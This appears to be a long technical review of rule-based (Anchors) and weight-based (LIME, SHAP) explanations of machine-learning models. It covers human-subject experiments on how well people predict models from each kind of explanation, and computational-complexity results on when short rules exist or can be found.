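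Ribeiro and colleagues used random test records, so general knowledge could help their participants. It may have helped on the recidivism data, where precision was 83.1 percent before participants saw any explanations. On Adult it was 54.8 percent, which suggests that general knowledge helped little there.

Balancing the data also overrepresents the model's errors. The model was wrong on half of the inputs that Hase and Bansal selected, compared with about one in six in the ordinary Adult test data. Models probably make more of their errors near the decision boundary, where anchors tend to be long and cover few inputs. If so, the balanced test makes anchors look less useful than they would be for typical records.

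### Practice and small samples

In the 2018 experiment, the round without explanations always came first, so some of the later improvement may be due to practice. This affects the comparison between explanations and no explanations more than the comparison between anchors and LIME, because the anchor and LIME groups had the same amount of practice.

Hase and Bansal used the same examples and test inputs in both rounds to control for differences between inputs. They attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but no group repeated the test without explanations, so seeing the same material twice could also have raised accuracy. It can't have raised it much, because accuracy barely changed for several methods and fell for one.

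Both experiments had few participants per condition. In the 2018 study, 13 people used each method on each dataset. The perfect precision on Adult comes from 56 predictions, and the 97.8 percent on recidivism from about 32. Hase and Bansal had only 39 completed or partly completed tests for ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four people for each. Each person gave many answers, so one unusually good or bad participant could noticeably change a result.

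The 2018 study suggests that anchors help people know which predictions to trust, which is what an auditor who can set aside unclear cases for further investigation needs. The 2020 study is closer to the task of a loan adviser who has to tell every client what the bank's model will decide, although the study balanced its cases by whether the model was right, and the adviser's clients wouldn't be balanced this way.

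### Later experiments with Anchors

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) adapted the forward test to a harder task. Their 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted the output of detectors that try to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human writing. Each person saw explanations from one method for one of three detectors.

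| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after | p-value | Expected help with predicting (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | .006 | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | .551 | 2.84 |

With 12 people per method and 18 documents per person, the Anchors result amounts to 151 correct answers instead of 150. LIME made people significantly worse at predicting the detectors, although they had expected it to help the most.

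This was a weak test of anchors, however. With its default settings, the Anchors software often couldn't finish explaining one document within an hour, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the precision threshold to 0.75. Also, only a third of the test documents were chosen because they shared an anchor with a document that participants had studied, and the rules probably didn't apply to many of the others.

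In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) followed Hase and Bansal's setup with 23 crowd workers and models trained on the Adult dataset. After seeing anchors, people improved their predictions in 19 percent of cases and made them worse in 31 percent. With LIME, the figures were 15 and 38 percent. With the team's own method, which writes explanations as ordinary sentences, they were 46 and 19 percent. Their method's advantage needs independent confirmation, but the team's interest in it affects the comparison between LIME and Anchors less.

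None of these later results confirms LIME's advantage on Adult. A simulated reader in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) did better with LIME than with Anchors, but it received an explanation of each test input, and Hase and Bansal deliberately withheld those explanations in their forward test. In experiments with people, LIME's measured effect ranges from a gain of 11 points on Adult to a loss of 10 points on the text detectors. Anchors have never produced a significant gain in these forced-answer experiments.

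### Do people know which explanations help them?

In the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were also more precise with anchors. Most participants were right about precision, but the poll didn't ask which method would let participants predict more cases.

Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation showed why the model made its prediction. LIME scored higher than Anchors on both datasets, with 5.36 against 4.99 on Adult and 4.78 against 3.86 on the reviews. But higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. On Adult, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in people's accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. That range includes zero, but it doesn't rule out a modest positive relationship.

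Preferences can also depend on wording. In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021), people preferred Anchors to LIME as an explanation of what a smart home had detected, but they liked a reworded version of LIME with the same sensor features about as much as Anchors. Trust may be an even worse guide than preference. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six ways of displaying explanations of a biased loan model, including LIME and Anchors, and reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust.

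### Predicting the model or making the right decision

People who use a model at work often need to judge the case itself, so they must notice when the model is wrong. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested whether anchors help with this. They asked 300 crowd workers to judge either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some participants saw no model output, some saw only the model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an anchor. Each participant judged 50 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

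On the income task, participants who saw the prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, but adding an anchor made no significant difference (p = .28). On the reoffending task, which used the COMPAS data, neither the prediction nor the anchor significantly improved accuracy.

Anchors also did not make people better at telling when to ignore the model. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, by a similar margin with and without an anchor. On COMPAS, 10 of the 50 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the model, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw an anchor.

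## What determines whether people do better with rules or with weights?

In a large 2026 experiment, people predicted a model better with rules than with weights when its features interacted in complicated ways, but they needed to see the rules while answering. Weights were easier to use from memory. There is weaker evidence that it matters whether the explanation is shown as a chart or as text. The task also matters, because rules can help people name the feature behind a prediction without helping them predict the model's next output.

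### Trees and weights for wine and mushrooms

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 online participants on two small neural networks. One predicted the quality of wines and the other whether mushrooms were edible, each from six attributes. Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms helped little. Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions and didn't take part, so the results apply to people who could already read both formats.

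The explanations were global, so participants saw the same decision tree or list of weights for every case, whereas Anchors and LIME produce a new explanation for each instance. Rawshan and colleagues chose this design because people tend to apply one rule broadly instead of forming a new one each time. Their results are about rules and weights as formats and apply to anchors only indirectly.

One group worked with a tree, another with weights, and a third, "hybrid" group with one or the other at random. Each participant first predicted the network's output for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each. They then tried to change its prediction in 40 more cases, without feedback. The explanation was visible on some trials, and participants had to remember it on others. There were about 27,000 trials in total.

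On mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7 percent of outputs correctly, compared with 65.6 percent for people who could see the weights. On wine, people who could see the tree scored 74.8 percent. Without the tree in view, accuracy fell to 63.9 percent on both datasets. People given weights did about as well from memory as with them in view, scoring 72.3 percent from memory on wine.

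Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights were most helpful for wine and rules for mushrooms. But for predicting the network's output, they report an advantage for weights on wine only in trials where participants could not see the explanation. They list only differences with p < .005, so a smaller advantage may also exist when the explanation is visible. Someone who can look at the explanation while predicting therefore has a reason to prefer rules for the mushroom model, but no clear reason to prefer weights for the wine model.

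### Does the shape of the model explain the difference?

A weight represents a feature as always pushing the prediction in the same direction. In the earlier model of card payments, a foreign card counts in favor at a foreign shop and against at a domestic one, so no single weight can describe its effect. A tree can describe it with two levels of conditions.

The mushroom data had more non-linear relationships than the wine data, which fits this account. But poor fidelity can't fully explain why people did badly with weights on mushrooms. Rawshan and colleagues selected the cases so that each explanation agreed with the network 90 percent of the time. Someone who added up the weights perfectly would have scored 90 percent, far above the 65.6 percent that participants actually scored. They must have had trouble applying the weights or given up on them.

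The mushroom tree also had two fewer final branches than the wine tree, which Rawshan and colleagues mention as another possible cause. Two datasets aren't enough to separate the explanations. A better test would keep the features and tree size the same and change only how the model combines the features.

The type of model being explained also affects fidelity. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, explained a classifier of movie reviews with several methods and concluded that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rules. A logistic regression surrogate with 10,000 words as features agreed with the classifier 99 percent of the time, while a tree with 20 rules agreed 76 percent of the time. But the classifier was itself linear, so another linear model could copy it almost exactly. The tree would probably have had higher fidelity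 than the logistic regression if the classifier had been made of a few nested conditions.

The scores for local explanations are harder to compare because they measure different things. LIME's 0.92 is a correlation between its weights and changes in the model's output, while Anchors' 0.65 is the share of cases that its rules predicted correctly.

### How people use each format

To find out how people reason with these explanations, Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while using them. To predict the model from weights, students used one of two strategies:

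- Approximate calculation: multiply the largest values by their weights, add up the results roughly and check whether the total is above zero.
- Feature attribution: skip the arithmetic, remember which attributes count for or against a class, and judge from how high or low each value looks.

With a tree, students started at the top and compared one value at a time with a threshold. They did the same from memory when the tree wasn't visible, but some remembered the wrong attribute or the wrong number. One student used a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72.

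To change a prediction, some students given weights calculated how far the total was from zero and divided that distance by the weight of one attribute. Others estimated the change intuitively. Students given a tree moved a value across a threshold, usually the one at the top of the tree or the last one on the path. With either format, some repeated a change they had made in an earlier trial, even though it might not work for the new case.

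A tree is harder to remember than a set of weights, perhaps because one forgotten item can spoil a whole path. To follow a path with three conditions, a person has to recall an attribute, a threshold and the next branch for each condition, and then the class at the end. If a person recalls each of these ten items correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, they recall the whole path correctly only 35 percent of the time. A person who forgets one of six weights may still get the right answer from the other five.

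But the experiment doesn't fully confirm this account. Some participants had a tree with two levels or a set of three weights, while others had three levels or six weights. The extra complexity had no significant effect, although a heavier memory load should have hurt performance. Perhaps the difference in complexity was too small to matter.

People with weights may also have relied on feedback rather than memory. They saw the network's answer after every prediction, so they could have learned which attributes mattered without using the weights. No group worked without an explanation, so it's unclear how much of the 72.3 percent came from the weights and how much from practice.

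### A simulated reader with a limited memory

Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model of a reader, called CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model). Its main parts are a memory, a way of reaching a decision from uncertain evidence, and a controller that chooses a strategy.

The memory stores each weight, and each part of a tree, as a separate item. An item's activation is

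ln(Σ 1/√Δt) − mismatches + random noise,

where the sum runs over all past uses of the item, Δt is the time since each use, and mismatches are differences between the item and what the reader is trying to recall. The reader remembers an item if its activation is above a threshold. Suppose someone used a weight 1, 4 and 16 minutes ago. Leaving out mismatches and noise, its activation is ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.56. If they used it only once, 16 minutes ago, it's −1.39. Frequent and recent use therefore makes an item easier to recall.

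Next comes the decision. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

e = |Σ wx| / Σ |wx|,

where each wx is an attribute's value multiplied by its weight. If three attributes contribute 6, 2 and 1, they all agree and e is 1. If they contribute 6, −2 and −1, e is only 0.33. For a tree, the evidence is the total distance between the values and the thresholds on the path, so a wine with 13 percent alcohol is easier to sort at a threshold of 11 than one with 11.1 percent.

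The simulated reader chooses the class that the evidence favors with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2ae/ν²)),

where a is the effort spent and ν is the noise in the person's thinking. If 2a/ν² is 3, the reader chooses that class 95 percent of the time in the first example and 73 percent in the second. More effort makes the choice more reliable but also slower.

The controller learns to choose the strategy with the best balance of accuracy and time, scored as the probability of being right minus a penalty of γ per second. In the hybrid condition with the wine data, following the tree took 9.1 seconds and feature attribution took 11.1. The controller favored the tree, although feature attribution was slightly more accurate.

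The simulation also suggests that people given the same weights can do well or badly depending on how they use them, and that doing the arithmetic can make them less accurate. On wine, approximate calculation was right only 48.1 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 73.3 percent for feature attribution. On mushrooms, calculation did better, at 62.7 percent compared with 52.8 percent for attribution. Rawshan and colleagues explain the difference by the wine data's larger values, which are harder to add up mentally.

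Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to each participant. Across 12 conditions, the model's average accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 and typically differed from it by 1.8 percentage points. The fit is close, but it was measured on the same trials used to set the model's parameters. Predicting how new people would do with a new explanation would be a harder test. Rawshan and colleagues recommend using the model to develop hypotheses and say that studies with real users are still needed.

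### Why it's harder to change a prediction

In the second half of the experiment, participants had to change one attribute by just enough to flip the network's prediction. On wine, people with weights succeeded in 43.6 percent of trials and people with trees in 26.8 percent. On mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly.

Rawshan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need to reason backwards. But the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for ordinary predictions, because guessing would score 50 percent on ordinary predictions and has no set score on this task. The task order was also fixed, and participants got no feedback on their changes.

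For trees, part of the problem lies in the explanation. The table shows how often CoXAM's simulated readers, who could see the explanation, flipped its prediction and the network's prediction on the wine dataset.

| Strategy | Flipped the explanation's prediction | Flipped the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a threshold in the tree | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Calculating a change from the weights | 57.0% | 47.3% |
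| Estimating a change from the weights | 55.8% | 50.3% |

Simulated readers who used the tree's thresholds were at least as good at changing the explanation's prediction as those who used weights. They were worse at changing the network's prediction because the tree put its thresholds in the wrong places. Real participants with trees made smaller changes than those with weights, probably because they aimed just past a threshold. LORE's counterfactual instances can fail for the same reason. In the simulation, larger changes were more successful with every strategy.

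The simulated readers with trees also repeated an earlier change in about 43 percent of trials. On the wine data, with the tree visible, repeating a change flipped the network's prediction only about a fifth of the time. The advantage of weights in this task may therefore come mostly from badly placed thresholds and the temptation to repeat earlier changes, so it doesn't show that people understand weights better.

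### Naming the deciding feature

Experiments with explanations of single cases show that rules direct people's attention to the right features. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested this with a fictitious system that advised people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. The 45 participants didn't have diabetes but imagined that they did. One group saw rules, for example, that the system advises a lower dose when the temperature is below 10 degrees and would advise a normal dose above 30. A second group saw two similar past days, one for each kind of advice. A third saw no explanations.

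After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the advice in 30 new cases and named the factor that decided it. Each case listed three factors, so guessing would identify the right one a third of the time. Explanation style accounted for about 41 percent of the variance in how often people named the right factor (p < .001). People who had seen rules did better than both other groups, while examples gave no significant benefit. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice (p = .264).

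The rules gave the system's real thresholds, so poor fidelity can't explain this. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the advice may have been too intuitive, because people without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70 percent of the time. Participants also said they found it hard to apply what they had learned to new situations. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences.

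The comparison was between rules and examples, so it can't show whether weights would have helped more. Delaunay tested LIME, Anchors and counterfactual examples on 280 people, using one model that predicted the risk of reoffending and another that predicted obesity. Participants assessed four people, saw the model's prediction and an explanation, and then picked the features they thought the model had used. Each explanation appeared as a chart or text, and a control group saw none.

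The type of explanation affected the share of picked features that appeared in the explanation (p < .001 for both models). The median share was 0.9 with anchors for the obesity model, above 0.5 with LIME for both models, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than in the control group.

The low score for counterfactuals is partly due to the measure. In one of Delaunay's examples, the counterfactual included two features, the anchor three and LIME five. Someone who correctly picks the counterfactual's two features and adds two of their own scores only 0.5. Anchors still beat LIME, even though a longer list makes it easier to score well by luck.

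But this task tests how well people read an explanation that is still in front of them. Delaunay acknowledges that asking people to reproduce the model's behavior on other examples could measure a deeper understanding. Rules may do well at the reading task simply because they are short.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment with explanations that highlight important features. Some people predicted the system's decisions accurately but described its rule wrongly. More people stated the right rule when the explanations were fully correct, but even those explanations didn't ensure accurate predictions. A study that measures only how well people predict decisions, or only how well they describe the rule, can therefore miss a difference in the other.

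### Charts or text?

LIME's weights usually appear as a bar chart and a rule as a sentence, so comparing the two may amount to comparing charts with text. Delaunay avoided this problem by showing every type of explanation in both forms. The form had no significant overall effect on whether people picked the right features.

The choice between text and charts seemed to matter for particular types of explanation. For the obesity model, people found more of the features named by LIME and Anchors when they read text, and more of those in the counterfactual when they saw a chart (p < .01 for the interaction). Charts also raised people's confidence in their own predictions more than text did. Neither result appeared for the reoffending model.

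The thesis reports 108 such tests across the two models. Nine were significant at the 5 percent level, and about five would be expected by chance. The effects of explanation type on feature picking are strong enough to stand out, but the effects of charts and text need confirmation. Delaunay tried only one design for each chart, so a better chart for rules might give different results.

### What people follow, like and trust

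An explanation can persuade people to follow advice without making them better at the task. In a second experiment, with 45 new participants, van der Waa and colleagues made the insulin advice wrong a third of the time and told participants during practice whether their decisions were right. In the test, people who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than people who saw neither, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions.

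The result for examples is strong (p < .001), but the result for rules is fragile (p = .049). The analysis leaves out a participant in the rule group who followed the advice only a third of the time. The difference between rules and examples wasn't significant (p = .068).

Delaunay's results suggest the opposite. For the obesity model, people who initially disagreed with it were more likely to switch to its prediction after seeing a counterfactual or no explanation than after seeing LIME or an anchor. That could mean rules and weights made people more critical, but the effect depended on whether they saw a chart or text, and it did not appear for the reoffending model.

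People also judge their own understanding poorly. In the first insulin experiment, people who saw rules rated their understanding higher than people who saw no explanation. But across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (r = −.007). Delaunay also found no correlation between people's sense of understanding and their ability to pick the right features. Some people in the control group commented on the quality of explanations they had never received.

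Cesarini and colleagues found that the most useful explanations weren't the ones people liked or trusted most. They timed 42 people classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, with and without explanations as hints. Anchors seemed to speed people up the most, although the paper reports no significance tests. The study measured whether explanations helped people read the reviews, not whether they helped people predict the model's output.

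The same people then rated four explanations of one review from 1 to 5, and chose the one they trusted most for another:

| Explanation | Scope | Average satisfaction | People who trusted it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights | global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree rules | global | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | local | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | local | 2.55 | 2 |

Satisfaction scores depend more on whether an explanation is global or local than on whether it uses rules or weights. Of the 39 people who gave a valid answer about trust, 36 chose a global explanation. Their comments suggest that they preferred words that sounded relevant to a movie review. A local explanation may name an odd word because the model relied on it, and seeing that word may make people trust the explanation less.

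## When does no short rule exist?

A short rule exists when a few conditions are enough to determine the model's prediction. There may be none if the instance is close to the decision boundary, if its class is rare, if many features each contribute a little, or if features matter only in combination. Anchors then tends to return a long rule that applies to very few instances.

### A rule with nine conditions

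In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, from the Adult dataset, a model puts a man's probability of earning more than $50,000 at only 0.57. The anchor for this prediction includes nine of his 12 features: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation. Almost any change to his record would flip the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the rule gives little insight beyond showing that he is near the model's decision boundary.

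Three of the nine conditions overlap because "husband" implies "married" and "male", so dropping the last two would barely change which real people the rule covers. But when Anchors fixes "husband" and copies the other values from another record, it can create a record for an unmarried female husband, which the model may classify differently. The rule may therefore be long partly because of the perturbation distribution.

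The published algorithm can always fall back on the full list of the instance's values as an anchor, but that anchor is useless for predicting the classifier's output on any other input.

Rules for rare classes must also be narrow. A rule's precision multiplied by its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule and belong to its class, so it can't exceed the class's share of inputs. Since an anchor's precision is at least τ, its coverage is at most the class's share divided by τ. If a model flags 1 percent of payments as fraud, a fraud anchor at τ = 0.95 can cover at most 1.05 percent of payments. With independent yes/no features that are each true half the time, every condition halves the coverage, so the rule needs at least seven conditions. A single condition could be enough if few inputs satisfied it.

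Many predictions are much easier to explain. In their 2016 tests, Ribeiro and colleagues found that two rules covered 65 percent of the Adult dataset. Another two covered 81 percent of a hospital dataset, where the model predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days, return later or never return. Both models were ensembles of 400 trees, so even a complicated model can behave simply on most of its inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the rules to maximize coverage and acknowledge that these datasets offer good conditions for anchors.

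### Many features that each count a little

Suppose a model takes a majority vote of n yes/no features, where n is odd. Each feature is true half the time, independently of the others, and all of them are true for the instance. A rule fixes k features as true.

In an altered input, about half of the other n − k features are true. The expected number of true features is k + (n − k)/2, which is k/2 more than half of n. The standard deviation is √(n − k)/2. The rule's precision is therefore approximately

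Φ(k/√(n − k)),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It reaches 0.95 when k/√(n − k) is 1.645, so the rule needs slightly fewer than 1.645√n conditions.

| Features | Conditions for precision 0.95 | Coverage | Conditions for precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 6 |
| 101 | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 51 |
| 1,001 | 51 | 1 in 2 × 10^15 | 501 |
| 10,001 | 164 | 1 in 2 × 10^49 | 5,001 |

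With 101 features, the rule includes only 16 percent of them, but its coverage is 2^(−16), or about 0.0015 percent. With 10,001 features, it includes 1.6 percent of them and will almost certainly never apply to another input.

Choosing different conditions would not make the rule shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* proves that, for a linear model with features like these, the shortest rule takes the features in order of how strongly they support the prediction. In a majority vote all features count equally, so any 16 of the 101 form a shortest rule. There are about 1.6 × 10^18 such rules, and which one the user sees is a matter of chance.

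A linear model can have a short rule if a few features dominate. In one of the paper's examples, five features have weights of 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and the model predicts "yes" when the total is at least 5. The instance has the first, fourth and fifth features. Fixing the first as present gives a precision of 0.5. Also fixing the third as absent raises the precision to 0.875, and then fixing the fourth as present raises it to 1.

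Weights describe the majority vote in one line, since each of the 101 features counts for one vote and 51 votes win. This description applies to every input, whereas the 16-condition rule applies to one in 65,536. But it has this advantage only if it includes all the features. An explanation limited to five features, as LIME's often are, would leave out 96 votes. Someone who predicted the outcome from the majority of the five included votes would agree with the model less than 60 percent of the time.

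A rule could also be short if a predicate could refer to the number of true features. For example, "at least 51 features are true" would be a single condition with precision 1. So whether a short rule exists depends on the available predicates as well as the model.

### A long rule doesn't always mean a close call

The 16-condition rule in the last example explains an input with a unanimous vote, which is as far from the decision boundary as an input can be. An instance with only 51 true features would also need 16 conditions, because precision depends only on the features that the rule fixes. The other features vary freely, so their original values don't matter.

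The length of the rule does reflect how close the vote was if the sampler stays closer to the instance. Suppose the sampler keeps each feature outside the rule unchanged half the time and otherwise draws a new value. For the unanimous instance, the empty rule is now an anchor, with a precision above 0.999. For the instance with 51 votes, the empty rule's precision is only about 0.52, and an anchor needs about 24 conditions.

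### Features that matter only together

Suppose a model predicts "yes" when the number of true features is even. As before, each feature is true half the time, independently of the others. If a rule leaves even one feature free, that feature is equally likely to make the count even or odd, so the rule's precision is exactly 0.5. The only anchor is therefore the rule that fixes every feature, which with 20 features covers about one input in a million.

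Precision can't guide a search that adds one condition at a time here, because every candidate has a precision of 0.5 until the last feature completes the list, when precision jumps to 1. A wider beam doesn't help, because the candidates in each earlier round all have the same precision.

Although this model is easy to describe in a sentence, a list of feature weights can't express it any more than a short rule can. No feature on its own is correlated with the class, so the best linear fit over all inputs gives every feature a weight of zero.

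Anchors can also miss a short rule that does exist. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, consider a model with many features whose prediction depends only on whether two of them are equal, much as the earlier payment model compared the card and the shop. Fixing both features gives a precision of 1, but fixing either one alone leaves it at 0.5, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. Greedy search may therefore add every irrelevant feature before it finds the pair.

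That is the worst case. If the search breaks ties at random, it picks an average of (d − 2)/3 irrelevant features before one of the two relevant ones, where d is the total number of features. Adding the other relevant feature then raises the precision to 1, and the search stops. With 50 features, the average rule has 18 conditions when two would be enough. With a beam width of 10, the search has about a 36 percent chance of keeping at least one relevant feature in the first round and finding the pair in the next. Blanc and colleagues note that similar examples can also make beam search fail.

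### How hard is it to find the shortest rule?

Better search methods can fix some of these failures, but no efficient method can fix all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The main results are in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021), which studies models built from logical gates, with independent yes/no features that are each true half the time. The question is whether fixing some set of at most k features at the instance's values gives a precision of at least τ.

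They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every τ strictly between 0 and 1. The name reflects two separate difficulties:

- NP: there are exponentially many sets of features to consider.
- PP: even for one set, it is hard to decide exactly whether the precision reaches τ, because this can require counting an enormous number of inputs.

Sampling largely removes the second difficulty if small errors are acceptable. Suppose a method only has to distinguish sets with precision of at least τ from sets with precision below τ − γ. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) show in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, an earlier version of the work, that 2 ln(3)/γ² samples give the right answer at least two thirds of the time. For γ = 0.05, that is 879 samples, and more samples make an error less likely.

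Unless P = NP, even with this tolerance no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a rule within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above 0. Returning all d features is already within a factor of d of the shortest, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee to do much better than the full list on every model.

The proof builds a logic puzzle into a model. The model predicts "yes" if its first block of features solves the puzzle, or if every feature in a second block is true. All features are true for the instance, so the prediction is "yes". If the puzzle has a solution, a short rule can fix the features that the solution needs. If it has no solution, a rule has to fix nearly all of the second block. The second block can be very long, so even a rough estimate of the shortest rule's length would show whether the puzzle has a solution. An efficient way to estimate that length would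 therefore efficiently solve an NP-complete problem.

These results also apply to neural networks, because a network can compute the same function as such a circuit without being much larger. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) states the NP^PP-hardness result directly for networks that use the common ReLU activation.

With fair, independent features, the shortest anchor also has the largest coverage, so the hardness results apply to the problem that Anchors is designed to solve. However, Anchors usually samples from other distributions, and Wäldchen and colleagues only conjecture that the hardness carries over to many of those. They also stress in the 2019 version that their analysis is worst-case. Programs often solve NP-hard problems in practice, and the two rules that covered 65 percent of Adult show that real models can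 be much easier to explain than the ones in the proof.

### Which models are easier?

A short rule can be hard to find even for a model that people can read. For a decision tree, finding the shortest rule with precision τ is NP-hard, according to the survey of earlier results in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. Calculating the precision of a given rule is easy for a tree, but choosing the features may require trying a huge number of combinations.

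For linear models, by contrast, calculating a rule's precision exactly is hard, but the right order in which to add features is known, at least when each feature is true half the time. The paper's algorithm sorts the features by how strongly they support the prediction, then uses binary search to find how many the rule needs, estimating precision by sampling.

As with Anchors, a rule whose precision is very close to the threshold could need far too many samples. The algorithm makes this unlikely by choosing its threshold at random from a small range around τ. It runs in polynomial time, but according to the paper, it already needs a lot of computation for 500 features at fairly ordinary settings.

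The paper proves that a slightly higher threshold can multiply the length of the shortest rule by nearly the square root of the number of features. So if a rule is very long, it is worth checking whether a slightly lower threshold would allow a much shorter one.

Explaining a model's behavior on average can be easier than explaining one prediction. Bassan and colleagues look for a single set of features such that fixing them at an input's own values usually preserves that input's prediction. On a fixed dataset, they can find in polynomial time a set from which no feature can be removed, for any model whose predictions are quick to compute. If the features are also independent, they can find a set within a constant factor of the smallest possible size. For a single prediction by a neural network or tree ensemble, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation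 unless P = NP. But an explanation of average behavior is less specific. It might identify income and age as important across all applicants without giving the values that led to one applicant's refusal.

### A guarantee for most instances

Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results by weakening the goal. Their algorithm only has to succeed on most instances, and they compare the length of its rules with the average length of the shortest exceptionless rule over all inputs, instead of with the length of the shortest rule for the instance being explained. If that average is small, the algorithm finds rules with a maximum length that doesn't depend on the total number of features. It needs only queries to the black box, but the proof assumes independent yes/no features that are each true half the time.

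The algorithm is greedy, like the simplest version of Anchors, but it chooses features by their effect on noise sensitivity instead of precision. Noise sensitivity is the probability that a prediction changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn. At each step, the algorithm adds the feature that, if fixed, would reduce this probability the most on average.

This works on the model that compares two features. Suppose each feature has a 10 percent chance of being redrawn, and so a 5 percent chance of changing. The prediction changes if exactly one of the two relevant features changes, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing one of them lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.095. The algorithm can therefore identify a relevant feature before the rule's precision improves.

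Some classifiers have no short exceptionless rules. For a majority vote of 101 features, the shortest such rule for any instance has 51 conditions. When the class depends on whether an even number of features are present, every such rule must include all the features. The guaranteed limit on rule length is also loose, even for simpler models. It depends on the reciprocals of the allowed error and the allowed share of failed instances, and the proof raises both reciprocals to powers above 25. At realistic settings, the limit would be far larger than the number of features in most datasets.

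### What a long rule reveals

For the man in the Adult example, the long anchor shows that the prediction would almost always stay the same if Anchors replaced his type of employer, capital gain and weekly hours with another person's. The model may still use these features. Most people in Adult have no capital gain, so copying another person's value rarely changes his.

The rule also doesn't show which of its nine conditions matter most or why there are so many. The same kind of long list can result from an instance near the decision boundary, a rare class, a model that takes a majority vote or checks whether a count is even, or a search that picked irrelevant features.

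The precision after each added condition can help to tell these cases apart. For the majority vote of 101 features, it rises steadily:

| Conditions | Majority vote | Even or odd count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

A steady rise in precision as conditions are added suggests that many features contribute separately. If precision stays flat and then jumps, the last few conditions probably have their effect in combination, and some of the earlier ones may be unnecessary. Removing conditions one at a time and remeasuring precision would reveal many of the unnecessary ones. If the black box also outputs probabilities, a value such as 0.57 shows directly that the prediction was close.

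### Do weights work better near the boundary?

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be better than a very long anchor, because its weights can at least show which features count for and against a prediction near the decision boundary. They repeat their warning that people may apply the weights too widely.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) report in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* that weights can also be harder to understand near the boundary. They tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 24 using LIME and 22 using SHAP. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five features. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants couldn't rely on general knowledge.

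Participants studied explanations of three homes that the model had classified as low-price. They then answered questions about how the features affected its predictions for two other low-price homes, one far from the decision boundary and one closer to it. They earned two points for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and scored zero for "I do not know".

| Method | Average score, far from the boundary | Average score, closer to the boundary |
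|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 |

The drop for SHAP was significant, but the change for LIME was not (p = 0.42). SHAP's clear advantage far from the boundary disappeared closer to it. But the study used only one home at each distance, so some other difference between the two homes could have caused the drop. The study also didn't test rules, so it can't show whether a long anchor would have been easier to understand.

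Explanations of several inputs near the boundary may be more useful than an explanation of one. In a later task, participants predicted the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. They predicted the same two again after seeing explanations of other homes near the boundary, some of which the model had also misclassified. Correct predictions rose from 20 to 31 out of 48 with LIME, and from 15 to 23 out of 44 with SHAP. No group repeated the task without the extra explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

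A counterfactual is an alternative that can be short when an anchor is long. The table compares the two for the models in this section, with anchors at τ = 0.95 and each feature drawn as a fair coin flip.

| Model and instance | Conditions in the shortest anchor | Fewest changes that flip the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 101, all true | 16 | 51 |
| Majority of 101, 51 true | 16 | 1 |
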